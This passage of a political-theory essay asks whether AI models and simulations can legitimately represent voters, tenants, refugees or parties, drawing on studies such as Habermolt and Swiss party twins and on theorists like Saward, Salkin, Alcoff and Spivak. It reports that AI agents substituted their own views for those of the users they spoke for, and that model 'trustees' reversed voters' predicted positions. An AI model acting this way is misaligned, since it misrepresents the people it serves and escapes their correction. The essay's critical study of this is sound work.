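| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles | 92% | 86% |
| Profiles earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Profiles earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

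The researchers describe a trade-off in which a trustee gains both expertise and bias. Most of the results fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that the model merely replaced the voter's view with its own. Every model's own position was already the expert one on all five settled topics, so a model that did this would look well informed on those topics and biased on the rest. Telling the two explanations apart would require a topic on which the model's first answer was wrong, to see whether reasoning about the voter's interests corrected it. In the one large exception, GPT-4o mini did worse as a trustee on tariffs, where only 3 per cent of its votes matched the free-trade consensus, compared with 64 per cent when it acted as a delegate. The researchers suspect that this small model couldn't estimate people's interests reliably.

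Rehfeld's distinctions separate Burke's trustee, who aimed at the good of the nation, from these trustees, which had to work out what was good for one voter at a time. Yet their answers were close to what the models judged good for society. On universal healthcare, three of the four models gave practically every profile the vote that matched the model's own position, whatever the person's income. The policy might benefit everyone in the 100 profiles, but a trustee that almost never finds a conflict between a person's interests and the common good may be giving little consideration to that person's interests.

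For the Republican profiles, the change from 19 to 62 per cent means that the trustees reversed at least four in ten of the votes that the same models had predicted as delegates. Pitkin allowed a representative to depart from people's wishes occasionally and with an explanation. The models gave a reason for each vote, but the voters were fictional, so nobody could object to it or say that the delegate's prediction had been wrong. The models are also old now, so we can't tell from the study how far a current one would drift, although the larger models drifted further than the smaller ones.

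### Agents that people appoint

Users of the public website Habermolt do appoint their representatives, which are AI agents (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views in a document called its memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the consensus statements other agents have proposed, and may propose one of its own. The Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, then picks the winning statement. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and the site recalculates the result. At the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 discussions.

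This is a fairly ordinary kind of authorization, like giving someone power of attorney, but it is very broad. Users don't have to know about most of the discussions their agents join, so they have consented to being represented in general, not to any particular statement. How much that matters depends on whether the agents say what their users would have said.

There are signs that they often don't. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Having more notes on a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions from agents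 that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a variety of models, were as similar as those from the site's own agents. The users may think alike, but that wouldn't easily explain why interviews made the opinions more varied. Low and colleagues suspect that the model falls back on its own view of a topic when it should use what it knows about the user. An agent that does this is acting as a trustee, and users had no reason to think they were appointing one.

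Users could have caught this, and a weekly email shows each of them the action that another model considers most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. A correction also applies only to what the agent writes later. The user has to find and change each earlier opinion in similar discussions, so they have more to check as the agent does more for them.

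The researchers also did not ask users whether the winning statements represented them. Instead, two other models compared each statement with a simple baseline summary from the point of view of each user's agent. Both rated the site's own method highly, but they disagreed widely about summaries written by a model instructed to be specific, which makes them a poor substitute for asking the users. One chose these summaries over the baseline in 26 per cent of the clear verdicts, and the other in 87 per cent.

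### Who can appoint for a category

Someone who appoints an agent for herself chooses it and can get rid of it. A group can do the same if it has rules about who its members are, how they decide, and when a decision binds those who voted against it. Unions and political parties have such rules, but women over 60, Catholics in Ohio, and people on low incomes do not. Nobody has a list of the people in these groups, they never all meet, and a vote among some of them could not bind the others.

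Many individual appointments don't amount to an appointment by the group. If 3,000 women over 60 joined Habermolt, their agents could speak for those 3,000, who would probably have more time and interest than other women their age. A union can speak for members who skipped the vote because they accepted its rules when they joined, but women don't accept any rules by turning 60. A woman over 60 may also be a nurse, a tenant and a Catholic, so people could present four different simulations as speaking for her, even though she chose none of them.

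An existing organisation could give its approval instead. Albrecht had this in mind when he recommended that refugee-led groups from Darfur review a persona like Amina. Such a group may know the camp well, and its approval would be much better than none. But it can pass on only as much authority as it has. A committee that the residents elected could reasonably appoint a spokesperson for the camp, while an association of exiles in Paris would first have to show who had appointed it.

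Some theorists regard a lottery as a form of authorization, so a deployer might draw 50 women over 60 at random and ask them to approve the model. This is better than a panel of volunteers, because every woman on the list used for the draw has the same chance of being chosen. But it doesn't settle who decided that 50 women could commit millions. When a government sets up a citizens' assembly, an elected authority makes that decision. A market-research firm has no such authority. The firm could also use a model to predict that most women over 60 would approve, but then it would be using the simulation as its own authorization.

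Sometimes a category of people becomes a body that can appoint representatives. The Sámi of Norway have elected their own parliament since 1989. To join the electoral roll, people must regard themselves as Sámi and have a family connection to the language, which can go back as far as a great-grandparent. Setting this up took an act of the national parliament and a disputable rule about who counts as Sámi. Residents of a refugee camp have more of what they need to become such a body than most categories do, because the camp has boundaries and a register.

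On the appointment view, therefore, a model may describe most of the groups that deployers simulate, but nobody can appoint it to represent them. This strictness is a drawback because unorganised people often need a spokesperson most, and charities and campaigners already speak for them. Theories of informal representation, which concern people who speak for a group without formal selection, start from that fact.

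### Digital twins of political parties

Political parties should be the easiest groups for this view to handle. They have members, officers and conferences, and Swiss parties hold assemblies of delegates to decide what to recommend before a national vote. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, built digital twins of six Swiss parties from the 2003–2023 records of 138 members of parliament. For each lawmaker, software linked speeches, votes and party documents to the policies at issue and the people those policies would affect. A model then used these records to answer as that lawmaker's agent.

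The test used 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Each agent explained a position that had to match its lawmaker's actual vote in parliament. Another model, acting as the party's twin, drafted four short statements, the agents rated and criticised them, and the twin tried again. This process ran for five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero also sorted the lawmakers into factions by their voting records. A statement counted as covering a faction if that faction's agents gave it an average of at least 3.75 out of 5 for representing their views. For comparison, the same agents rated the party's own press release on the same proposal.

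As a check, a model also rated the statements using transcripts of the lawmakers' speeches on those proposals instead of their earlier records. The last column gives the correlation between the two kinds of rating for the press releases, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Party | Proposals on which the twin clearly covered more factions | The same, with ratings from speeches | Correlation of the two ratings |
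|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not given |

The twins had an advantage over the party press offices because they revised their statements in response to the same simulated lawmakers who then graded them. The Liberals' lead mostly disappears when the ratings come from speeches. For the Centre and the People's Party, the two kinds of rating barely agree, so it is unclear how well those parties' agents represent their lawmakers. The result looks more solid for the Social Democrats and the Greens, whose twins probably did reflect more of the range of opinion among their lawmakers than the official statements did.

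This doesn't necessarily make a twin a better representative of its party. Before the 2026 vote on a climate fund, the Centre's press release and its twin both rejected the proposal. The twin's text begins "We oppose the constitutional amendment" and mentions pressure on the cantons and a danger of centralisation, neither of which is in the press release. But Gudiño-Rosero does not report that the party approved the twin or its text, so the twin has no established authority to say "we". Gudiño-Rosero also cautions that wider coverage doesn't make a statement more authentic, and that blending everyone's concerns into one voice can hide disagreements that voters need to know about.

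Coverage also gives every faction equal weight, whatever its size, whereas a party conference decides by counting votes. Parties have procedures partly so that they can take positions some members dislike. A leadership that leaves a losing faction out of a press release may be doing what the conference authorized, and a statement that restores the faction's concerns could undo the conference's decision.

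A party could authorize a twin. Its conference might adopt one for a limited purpose, such as answering voters' questions about the party's record, make a named officer responsible for the twin's mistakes, and keep the power to withdraw it. Because the mandate would come from the party's members, it wouldn't extend to everyone who votes for the party. A twin built only from lawmakers' records might represent even the members badly.

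### The dispute over political proxies

The other way to reach a collective decision is to give every citizen a personal agent and let the agents vote. Authorization seems straightforward here, because each citizen appoints their own agent. But Lazar and Manuali (2024) object to this in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, and their main objections would apply even if the agents predicted people's views perfectly. They list six things that democracy is good for: treating citizens as equals, authorizing those who hold power, letting people take part, settling conflicts in a way that losers can accept, changing minds through contact with others, and pooling knowledge.

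Lazar and Manuali argue that proxies do badly on several of these. "One cannot develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent", they write, any more than one could get fit by sending someone else to the gym. An agent that extrapolates from a survey treats its owner's preferences as fixed, whereas a citizen who argues with opponents may come to see their side. Lazar and Manuali think this has value whether or not it improves the decision. Proxies could also make a group worse at pooling knowledge. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters make mistakes independently. Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes, and the 36 Habermolt agents that opened with the same words give some reason to worry about this.

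Lazar and Manuali's argument about losers seems weaker. They say that people on the losing side would have little reason to accept a result from an opaque system. But if the agents cast ordinary votes and officials count them in the ordinary way, anyone can check the count, though the losers still can't check whether millions of ballots matched the wishes of the people they were cast for. That is a serious problem, but it concerns the agents' fidelity, which Lazar and Manuali had agreed to set aside.

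Cosmos Institute develops the point about civic virtue through Alexis de Tocqueville's defence of the jury. Tocqueville admitted that juries are slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but he valued them because they teach ordinary people to take responsibility for a decision. A perfect simulation of 12 jurors would produce the verdict without teaching anyone to take that responsibility.

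Supporters of proxies start with how little most citizens can take part now. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes elections as a very coarse signal because a voter has to accept all of her chosen candidate's views. An agent with information about a voter's views could help her with hundreds of ballot questions. It could vote without consulting her when her position was clear, and otherwise ask her as often as she liked. People with less money or time, who vote less often now, could have an equal say if everyone had equal access to an agent. The excerpt adds that we already leave most decisions to institutions we barely understand.

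Some evidence supports the claim about coarse signals. In an earlier chapter of the thesis on party twins, Gudiño-Rosero trained models on the choices Brazilian volunteers made among 67 policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted a volunteer's other choices better than assuming that each volunteer backed every proposal from the candidate on their side. But a model's choice between two policies could change with the order in which they appeared, and in some cases the answers were consistent less than 70 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

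The defenders also have a fair reply on civic virtue. A person who misses a meeting because she is at work learns nothing from it, and without a proxy she may have no say at all, so Lazar and Manuali's comparison with active citizenship sets the bar too high. They themselves accept that elected politicians often represent voters poorly and that the experiment is worth running. On the other side, AI Frontiers concedes that people form their preferences through education and debate, and that "The act of doing democracy makes democracy work". It imagines a legislature of millions of agents but concludes that for now we should want more human engagement.

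The two sides are closest on agents that advise. A tool that explains a ballot question leaves the decision to the voter, provided that it isn't slanted. They disagree more about agents that act, where the case for proxies depends heavily on the agent knowing when to ask its user. Habermolt tried something like this by letting each agent judge whether it knew enough about its user to take part. The agents went ahead and wrote suspiciously similar opinions, and few users stepped in. Requiring an agent to ask before every vote would avoid this, but would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

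AI Frontiers suggests that agents could even represent those who can't vote in lawmaking, including children, animals and future generations. None of these could appoint an agent, and animals and future generations could never dismiss one. Someone else would have to tell the agent what a forest animal or a person born in 2150 wants from a bill. The agent might still do some good, as a court-appointed guardian does for a small child, but the guardian answers to the court. Likewise, an agent for future generations would get its mandate from the legislators who set it up, and would speak for their idea of the future.

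## The view that audiences make someone a representative

Some political theorists hold that someone becomes a group's representative when they claim to speak for it, or when listeners treat them as its voice. For example, women over 60 have no way to appoint a spokesperson, yet officials and journalists regularly treat someone as speaking for them. These theorists count such cases as ordinary representation, while anyone who thinks representatives must be appointed has to count them as failed or fake. The theorists' view explains how software could end up speaking for people even though nobody chose it, which is hard to explain on the other views, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should let that happen.

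### Representation as a claim

The political theorist Michael Saward thinks Pitkin paid too much attention to the representative and took the represented as given. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that a politician who speaks for a district of "hard-working" people has already chosen one of several possible portraits of it. For Saward, representation is therefore a claim that people can dispute, even after the politician wins an election. In his terms, a maker puts forward a subject (here, the politician) that stands for an object (the district as portrayed), which is related to a referent (the actual district), and offers this claim to an audience.

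The subject is whoever or whatever represents the group. The object is the group as the claim portrays it, while the referent is the group itself. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait and the referent to Rembrandt himself.

Suppose a city council wants to demolish and rebuild a housing estate where 900 people live. A consultancy runs a discussion among eight simulated tenants and reports that tenants worry about rent but would move if the council paid their costs.

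| Part of the claim | In the simulated focus group |
|---|---|
| Maker | The consultancy, and any council officer who passes on its findings as the tenants' views |
| Subject | The eight simulated tenants |
| Object | "The tenants" as the findings portray them, anxious about rent but willing to move |
| Referent | The 900 people who live on the estate |
| Audience | The councillors who will vote on the plan |

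A candidate who says "I represent you" is both the maker and the subject of the claim. Saward also allows for cases where the two differ, as when someone tells Western politicians that Bono symbolises the needs of indebted countries. This distinction helps with the question of whether the avatar Amina or the research centre behind it is the representative. Amina is the subject and the centre is the maker, and only the centre can answer for the claim.

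As with Amina's remark about food aid, whether the output is a claim to represent anyone depends on how someone uses it. An officer who writes "tenants would accept relocation" is making such a claim, perhaps without noticing. Saward suggests that people usually spell out a claim when it is new or controversial and leave it implicit when its form is familiar. Simulated tenants are new, but the councillors receive the findings as an ordinary focus-group report with quotations and a chart. They have read many such reports and may not think to ask who took part.

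Critics question the need for a referent. A contributor to *Making representations*, an exchange about Saward's work, considers it unnecessary because people can argue over rival portrayals of a group without assuming that anything exists beyond those portrayals. That may be true of arguments between politicians, but the referent is worth keeping for a simulation because it distinguishes the eight simulated tenants from the 900 real people who would have to move.

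Saward expects people to challenge how others portray them. He calls this "reading back", and a typical challenge is "who are you to tell me what I want?" But he also warns that a claim can silence the people it describes, and that elites with better access to the technology of claim-making can use it as a weapon. On the estate, the consultancy makes its claim to the councillors in a report the tenants have never seen, so the tenants can't challenge it.

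### How listeners confer the role

The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues in *Speaking for Others* (2024) that a person or organisation becomes an informal representative when and because an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group. This process, which she calls audience conferral, doesn't require anyone to make a claim about who represents the group.

Her examples include Martin Luther King, who wrote that he had neither started nor suggested the Montgomery bus boycott. When the mayor asked a Black delegation who its spokesman was, everyone looked at King. He accepted the role, but others don't want it or don't know they have it. Salkin (2021) calls these people conscripted in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*. Critics and interviewers treated the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates as the voice of Black America, though he said, "I didn't ask for a crown."

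Salkin lists four ways an audience can make someone a group's representative. It may ascribe the person's statements to the group, as if the group's members had made them. It may treat the person as a credible source about the group's values, interests or preferences, or rely on their testimony when trying to understand what members want. It may also invite the person to stand in for the group where members' interests are at stake.

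All four could happen to a general-purpose chatbot even if neither the software company nor the people using it mean to give a group a representative. Suppose the council has no money for a focus group, and an officer asks a chatbot what tenants on such estates worry about. The reply seems sensible, so she begins to treat the chatbot as a credible source. The next day she asks whether tenants would prefer a cash payment or a guaranteed flat, and she relies on the chatbot's testimony when she removes the cash from the plan. A councillor finds a sentence from the chatbot in her briefing and ascribes it to the tenants by quoting it as their view. No tenant comes to the next meeting, so the chair invites the chatbot to stand in by asking the officer to put some questions to it "as a resident".

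Salkin defines an informal representative as an individual or a group, so her theory has to be extended to cover software. The extension could easily go too far. A census table is also a credible source about tenants, but it would be odd to call it their representative. In the 2021 article, Salkin takes the four kinds of treatment as signs of conferral. They don't all have to be present, but the more of them there are, the more certain the conferral is. For software, ascription and invitation seem to matter most. Nobody quotes a census table as a tenant's own words or offers it a tenant's seat at a meeting, but a chatbot that writes "we" makes it easy to do both.

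Salkin's two accounts also differ over what the audience has to believe. In the article, the audience must sincerely believe, or at least assume, that someone is a representative. During the boycott, Montgomery's mayor met three little-known ministers from outside King's organisation and told the press that they had agreed to a settlement with segregated seating. Salkin argues that the mayor didn't confer the role of representative on the ministers, because he was only pretending to see them that way, though he made newspaper readers more likely to confer it. The book instead defines conferral by how the audience treats someone.

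This difference affects whether a disclaimer can keep a chatbot from counting as a representative. An official might sincerely deny that the chatbot speaks for anyone but still rewrite the plan around its replies. Under the article's standard, the denial may be enough to show that the official did not confer representative status on it. Under the book's standard, labeling the answers as simulated makes no difference if readers then act as though the tenants had spoken.

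Conferral holds only for a particular audience and context, so the housing committee can't make the chatbot a representative in the eyes of the health department. But audiences copy one another, and Salkin warns that someone who accepts a spokesperson because others already do may repeat their mistake and help shut out newer voices. If the health department quoted the housing briefing, it would be relying on a chatbot it had never used and might not know about.

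### Why conferral is not authorization

Salkin insists that conferral is not a form of authorization, because authorizing someone means consciously giving them power, and an audience can give someone influence without realising it. She imagines Ambor, a student in a seminar with 14 white classmates. They turn to her to hear what it is like to grow up Black in the United States, although they know that she grew up in Jamaica. They are mistaken, but what she says will still shape how they see Black Americans. A chatbot with no information about the estate could influence the council's vote in the same way.

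A group's authorization gives a representative powers that influence alone does not. According to Salkin, authorized representatives have more discretion over how they speak for the group. They can make concessions on its behalf, and may sometimes criticise members who fail to honour a commitment made for them. Suppose the chair asks the chatbot whether the tenants would give up the playground in return for lower rents, and it answers yes. The tenants have conceded nothing, and the council could not fairly complain if they later fought to keep the playground.

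Salkin treats informality as a matter of degree. Representation becomes more formal as it gains a regular way of choosing representatives, a clear membership, established means of holding representatives to account, and written rules. A Habermolt agent has some of these features, since a known user sets it up and can correct it, but the officer's chatbot has none of them.

### When an audience may treat a model as a representative

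Because audiences have this power, Salkin thinks they have to decide whether to use it. She gives them a test with four conditions, which she admits are hard to meet. It must be reasonable to believe that the party knows enough to speak for the group in that context. The party must be willing. The group must have authorized it, or the party must be one that the group would authorize. There must also be no presumption against treating it as a representative, or the audience must have good grounds for setting that presumption aside. In the housing case, the councillors would have to apply the test.

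A model could meet the knowledge condition on narrow subjects. Salkin gives the example of a scholar who has spent years studying how tornado damage affects one neighbourhood, and so knows enough to speak for its residents about tornadoes. By the same reasoning, a model that had predicted the estate's recent survey answers about rent might meet the condition for rent, though not for schools. The officer's chatbot fails the condition because nobody had checked its answers, and fluent writing isn't evidence of knowledge.

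Willingness is a stranger condition to apply to software. A chatbot may write that it would be happy to speak for the residents, but it would probably write the same about almost any group if asked. Salkin included the condition to avoid burdening reluctant people with a weighty role. If a model carries no burden, that reason doesn't apply to it, but it does apply to the deployer, who will have to answer for mistakes, so the deployer can meet the condition on the model's behalf. A consultancy that sells simulated tenants as "the voice of residents" has volunteered. Albrecht described the avatars as an experiment with a concept, so his team had not volunteered, and a donor who took Amina as the refugees' spokesperson would be imposing the role on the research centre without its agreement.

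The group's authorization has to come from the tenants, not from the model or the deployer. But the words "would have" make this requirement easier to meet than one for formal appointment, because even a group with no officers or procedures can give evidence of what it would approve. The consultancy could show the simulated discussion to a random sample of real tenants and ask whether they wanted the council to rely on it. If most said yes, the councillors would have some grounds for treating the discussion as a summary of the tenants' concerns. They still couldn't treat it as able to bargain, because the tenants would not actually have authorized anyone.

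The last condition depends on who the group is. Members of dominant groups often assume that any member of a subordinated group can speak for all the others. When they assume this because they can't see those people as individuals, there is a presumption against treating one of them as a representative. Salkin thinks the presumption would remain very strong even if Ambor were the elected president of the university's Black Student Association and her classmates wanted her to speak for its Black students. A persona like Amina, one woman who stands in for a whole camp, relies on the same assumption. A deployer could try to rebut the presumption by showing disagreement among many simulated refugees, but would need evidence that real refugees disagree in those ways.

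Salkin accepts that outsiders can sometimes represent a group, but she sees a further presumption against some of them when the group's oppressors justified their rule by claiming that its members couldn't govern themselves. An outsider who speaks for such a group without deferring to it needs its authorization and must be in active conversation with its members. A model that works from a collection of documents has no such authorization and isn't in conversation with the members. Neither this presumption nor the earlier one would apply to simulating a group such as golfers.

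A well-tested model with a willing deployer could therefore meet the first two conditions, and for many groups the fourth. It would usually fail the third because nobody had asked the people concerned. Salkin also argues that representatives have duties to consult the people they represent and accept their criticism, and a deployer would have to do both.

### Acceptance by the people portrayed

Saward argues in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* (2016) that a claim gains democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency, the people the claim is about, continues to accept it under conditions that allow an open and uncoerced choice. For the focus group, that constituency is the tenants, so the councillors' belief in the report doesn't add to its legitimacy. The theorist Nadia Urbinati objected that Saward's approach makes representation a matter of audiences and performance.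 Saward replies in *Liminal representation* that audiences may hear a claim, but in a democracy it is up to constituencies to judge it.

This is close to Pitkin's symbolic view, which also makes acceptance the test. Under Saward's standard, however, people must accept the claim itself, intentionally and voluntarily, without threats or undue burdens. A tenants' association could adopt a chatbot as a mascot, and the tenants might become fond of it. That would make it a symbol of the estate, but it wouldn't mean the tenants had accepted that the chatbot can tell the council what they think about rent.

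The tenants would first have to learn that the focus group took place and see what it produced. They would also need a way to reject the findings without fearing for their place on the rehousing list. Their silence wouldn't be enough, because someone who never looked at an opinion hasn't intentionally accepted it. Most Habermolt users never revised what their agents wrote, but some may not have read it. Refugees in Metche would find it harder to judge freely, because an agency that asked them to approve an avatar might also be supplying their food. If the consultancy changed its model or instructions, the tenants would need another chance to judge, since acceptance has to continue.

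Saward also considers the wider setting, asking whether people have many places to make and challenge claims, whether they have equal access to the means of making them, and whether some groups are so marginal that nobody hears them. The prospects for legitimate representation are better where many kinds of people make many kinds of claim than where one source dominates. A deployer can simulate a thousand voices in an afternoon, but if they all come from one consultancy's model, they are still one source, and they could easily crowd out a tenant handing out leaflets.

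Where people can't judge freely, Saward allows a second-best test, which favours those trying to make free judgement possible. He gives the example of Ken Saro-Wiwa, the Nigerian writer who campaigned for marginalised groups and was killed for it. A simulation of people living under a dictatorship might pass this test if its deployer used it to argue for letting them speak, but it would fail if the deployer used it as a reason to stop trying to reach them.

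Saward separates democratic legitimacy from justice. A group's acceptance of a claim to represent it also doesn't guarantee that the claim is accurate. Tenants, for example, might gladly approve a description of themselves that understated how many were behind on rent.

### The charge of a dead end

Saward is a constructivist about representation, meaning he thinks representatives help create the groups and interests they appear to describe. Disch's *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* cites supporting research on how citizens learn, which found that political groups form and define their interests in response to representatives' messages and proposals. Fossen explains that this creates a problem for judging representatives by whether they do what people want. If they helped to shape those wants, the wants are not an independent standard.

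Ballacci, in *Constructivist Representation and Democracy*, calls the result a "normative deadlock". Constructivists set out to explain how people become politically active, he argues, but seem to have confirmed the elitist view that nobody can understand voters' preferences apart from the manoeuvres of elites. The worry applies to the estate. Suppose the council publicises the simulated tenants' willingness to move, and a survey six months later finds that the real tenants are willing too. The council could present the survey as proof that the simulation was right, but even an accurate survey couldn't show what the tenants would have thought without the publicity.

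Disch replies that we should judge the whole system by its reflexivity instead of looking for preferences that nobody has influenced. Saward, who takes up the idea, describes a reflexive system as one in which claim-makers are responsive and contestation is encouraged. By this standard, the council did nothing wrong merely by influencing the tenants, since every campaign tries to influence people. The important questions are whether the tenants also heard the case against moving, and whether their objections could still change the plan.

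This seems a good answer to the elitist conclusion, because elites can't shape people's wants at will. Saward gives the example of the 2005 British election, in which the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and the results did not support this portrayal. If people can reject a portrayal of themselves, democratic theorists can ask how easy it is for them to do so. Some facts about a group also don't depend on how anyone portrays it, such as whether a child in Metche has had a measles vaccination.

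Reflexivity is less useful for judging a single case because it is a property of a whole political system. A council with lively meetings and a free local press could still rely on one bad simulation. Another difficulty is where the standard comes from. Saward denies that he needs an independent moral standard. He says that his conditions merely describe what free acceptance involves, and he quotes the political theorist Anne Phillips, who says that wanting firm foundations doesn't show that they exist. But discounting acceptance that people gave under threat is already a moral choice, though one that most people would make. An agency that cared only about delivering food efficiently would need another reason to care whether refugees had accepted its avatar.

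### When a group meets its own simulation

A spokesperson can bring a group into being. For example, neighbours on an estate may not think of themselves as "the tenants" until somebody starts speaking in that name. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin said that informal representatives sometimes make groups "visible to themselves" by persuading people that they share interests and perhaps owe one another something. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whom Saward quotes, thought it about as true to say that the spokesperson creates the group as the reverse.

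Repeated simulation might have a similar effect, though this is conjecture because these theorists had human spokespeople in mind. The deployer chooses a category, such as low-income tenants, and the model produces a portrait of the people in it. If the council's letters and the local paper keep repeating that portrait, some tenants may start to describe themselves in its terms. Others may decide that their own views are unusual and keep quiet. The simulation would then match the next survey more closely, so its accuracy score would rise even though nobody had improved the model. If a developer trained a new model on that survey, the portrait would become harder to correct. Researchers could test for this effect by showing the simulated answers to a random half of the tenants and then surveying all of them.

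The portrait could also provoke the people it describes. Saward points out that claiming to represent a group can silence it only if the group has an identity, which its members can then use to object. Tenants who read in the newspaper that they are willing to move might hold their first meeting to deny it. They could elect a committee there, which would give the council someone to negotiate with.

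## The view that only members may speak for a group

On the strictest view of who may speak for a group, only its members may. The members of a tenants' committee qualify because they live on the estate and will have to move if the council demolishes it. A language model can't be a tenant or a refugee, so neither a test score nor a vote of approval could qualify it. The workshop participant who saw no point in Ask Amina, when millions of real refugees could tell their own stories, was close to this view.

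Few theorists accept the members-only rule without exceptions. But the reasons for it are the strongest case against using a simulation in place of people who can speak for themselves, and many of those reasons would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

### Alcoff on speaking for others

The white Canadian author Anne Cameron wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native Canadian women's lives in the first person, as if she were Native. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked her to "move over", and she agreed. The philosopher Linda Alcoff opens *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1994) with this case. According to Alcoff, the worry was that people would listen to Cameron and not to Native women, though nobody questioned Cameron's intentions.

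Alcoff traces the unease about such cases to two claims. One is that a speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what they say, and that nobody can simply set their own position aside. The other is that some positions are dangerous to speak from, because privileged people who speak for less privileged ones have often made their oppression worse. This can happen even when the speaker supports them. Officials who believe a complaint only after a respected outsider repeats it, for example, still do not trust the people who made it.

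Alcoff thinks it is hard to separate speaking for people from describing them. Anyone who speaks for refugees also says something about their situation, and a description of refugees may take the place of what they would have said. So a deployer can't show that an avatar doesn't speak for refugees just by calling it descriptive.

Alcoff nevertheless rejects a general retreat from speaking for others. A rule that people may speak only for their own group doesn't specify how to define the groups. If a white woman can't speak for all women, the groups may have to shrink until each contains one person. Alcoff is Panamanian-American, half white and half mestiza, and her membership in any group she might claim is open to dispute.

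Speaking only for oneself has drawbacks too. Alcoff describes a prestigious theorist whom her university invited to lecture on the political problems of postmodernism. He announced that, as a white man, he couldn't speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives behind the debate, and lectured on architecture instead. His audience, which included many white women and people from oppressed groups, was disappointed. Alcoff suggests that someone who stays silent about oppression may be abandoning a responsibility that comes with privilege, and that political coalitions seem to need people who speak for others. As President Bush prepared to invade Panama in 1989, he claimed to voice the wishes of the Panamanian people. Alcoff wants a way to reject his claim without also rejecting Rigoberta Menchú's claim to speak for Guatemalan Indians. She provisionally proposes a procedure for judging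 cases rather than a ban.

This defence of speaking for others supports simulation less than it might appear to. The responsibility to speak belongs to people, so a model neglects no duty by staying silent, although its deployer might. An aid agency that knows about hunger in a camp has a reason to speak up about it, but it can do so under its own name. That reason gives it no extra right to speak as a woman who lives there.

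### Spivak on being heard

The literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, in *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), criticises both people who speak for the oppressed and people who claim to have stopped. "Subaltern" is her word for people whom the powerful have cut off from any way to be heard, such as poor women under colonial rule. The French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze had said that the oppressed could speak for themselves and no longer needed intellectuals to do it. Spivak replies that they were still portraying the oppressed, while writing as if they had no position of their own. She distinguishes acting as someone's proxy (*Vertretung*) from depicting them (*Darstellung*), much as Fossen does, and a writer who gives up the first may still be doing the second.

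Spivak's best-known example is Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who hanged herself in Calcutta in 1926. She belonged to a group fighting for Indian independence and had been unable to carry out an assassination. She expected people to blame an illicit pregnancy, so she waited until she was menstruating. Decades later, Spivak asked a Bengali philosopher to look into the death. The philosopher spoke to Bhubaneswari's nieces and reported that it seemed to have been a case of illicit love.

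Bhubaneswari had tried to communicate, and the people around her couldn't read the message. This failure so unnerved Spivak that she wrote that the subaltern cannot speak. In *Critique of Postcolonial Reason* (1999), she called that line "an inadvisable remark". Her more careful wording is that the subaltern woman "cannot be heard or read".

If the listeners are at fault, a simulated speaker is the wrong remedy. The refugees in Chad had already answered the surveys that the UN team used to test its avatar. A model can also reproduce the listeners' mistake. If it learned about Bhubaneswari from her relatives, it would repeat the story about illicit love, and it would pass a test that compared its answers with theirs.

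Spivak's argument may make people outside official institutions look more silent than they are. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) ask whether the subaltern can speak outside the structures of the elite. They point to the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's work on the knowledge that Black women have built from experience and passed on through their communities. An official who has never heard a group's views may have looked for them in the wrong places, and the obvious remedy then is to ask its members.

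### What members add by being present

Political theorists have also defended the presence of disadvantaged groups in parliaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises four arguments from Anne Phillips, four from Jane Mansbridge and three from Melissa Williams. We can test which of these arguments depend on accuracy by supposing that a model always predicts correctly what a group's members would say.

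| Theorist | What members' presence is supposed to do | Would a perfectly accurate model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips | Give other members role models | No, because no member has gained a position |
| Phillips | Partly make up for past and continuing injustice | No, because the members are still outside |
| Phillips | Put overlooked interests on the agenda | Largely, if the deployer lets it raise topics nobody asked about |
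| Phillips | Revitalise democracy by drawing more people into politics | Probably not |
| Mansbridge | Improve communication where a group distrusts outsiders | Partly: it could report members' views, but they might not trust its reports back |
| Mansbridge | Develop new ideas where a group's interests aren't yet fully articulated | Doubtful |
| Mansbridge | Show that members of the group are able to rule | No |
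| Mansbridge | Make government more legitimate in the eyes of people who faced discrimination | Only if they accept the model, which accuracy doesn't guarantee |
| Williams | Give excluded people a voice in decisions | Partly: it could supply their arguments, but they wouldn't take part |
| Williams | Repair trust after repeated betrayal | No |
| Williams | Guarantee places to groups with a shared memory of marginalisation | No: it could recount the history, but the history is a reason to give people the places |

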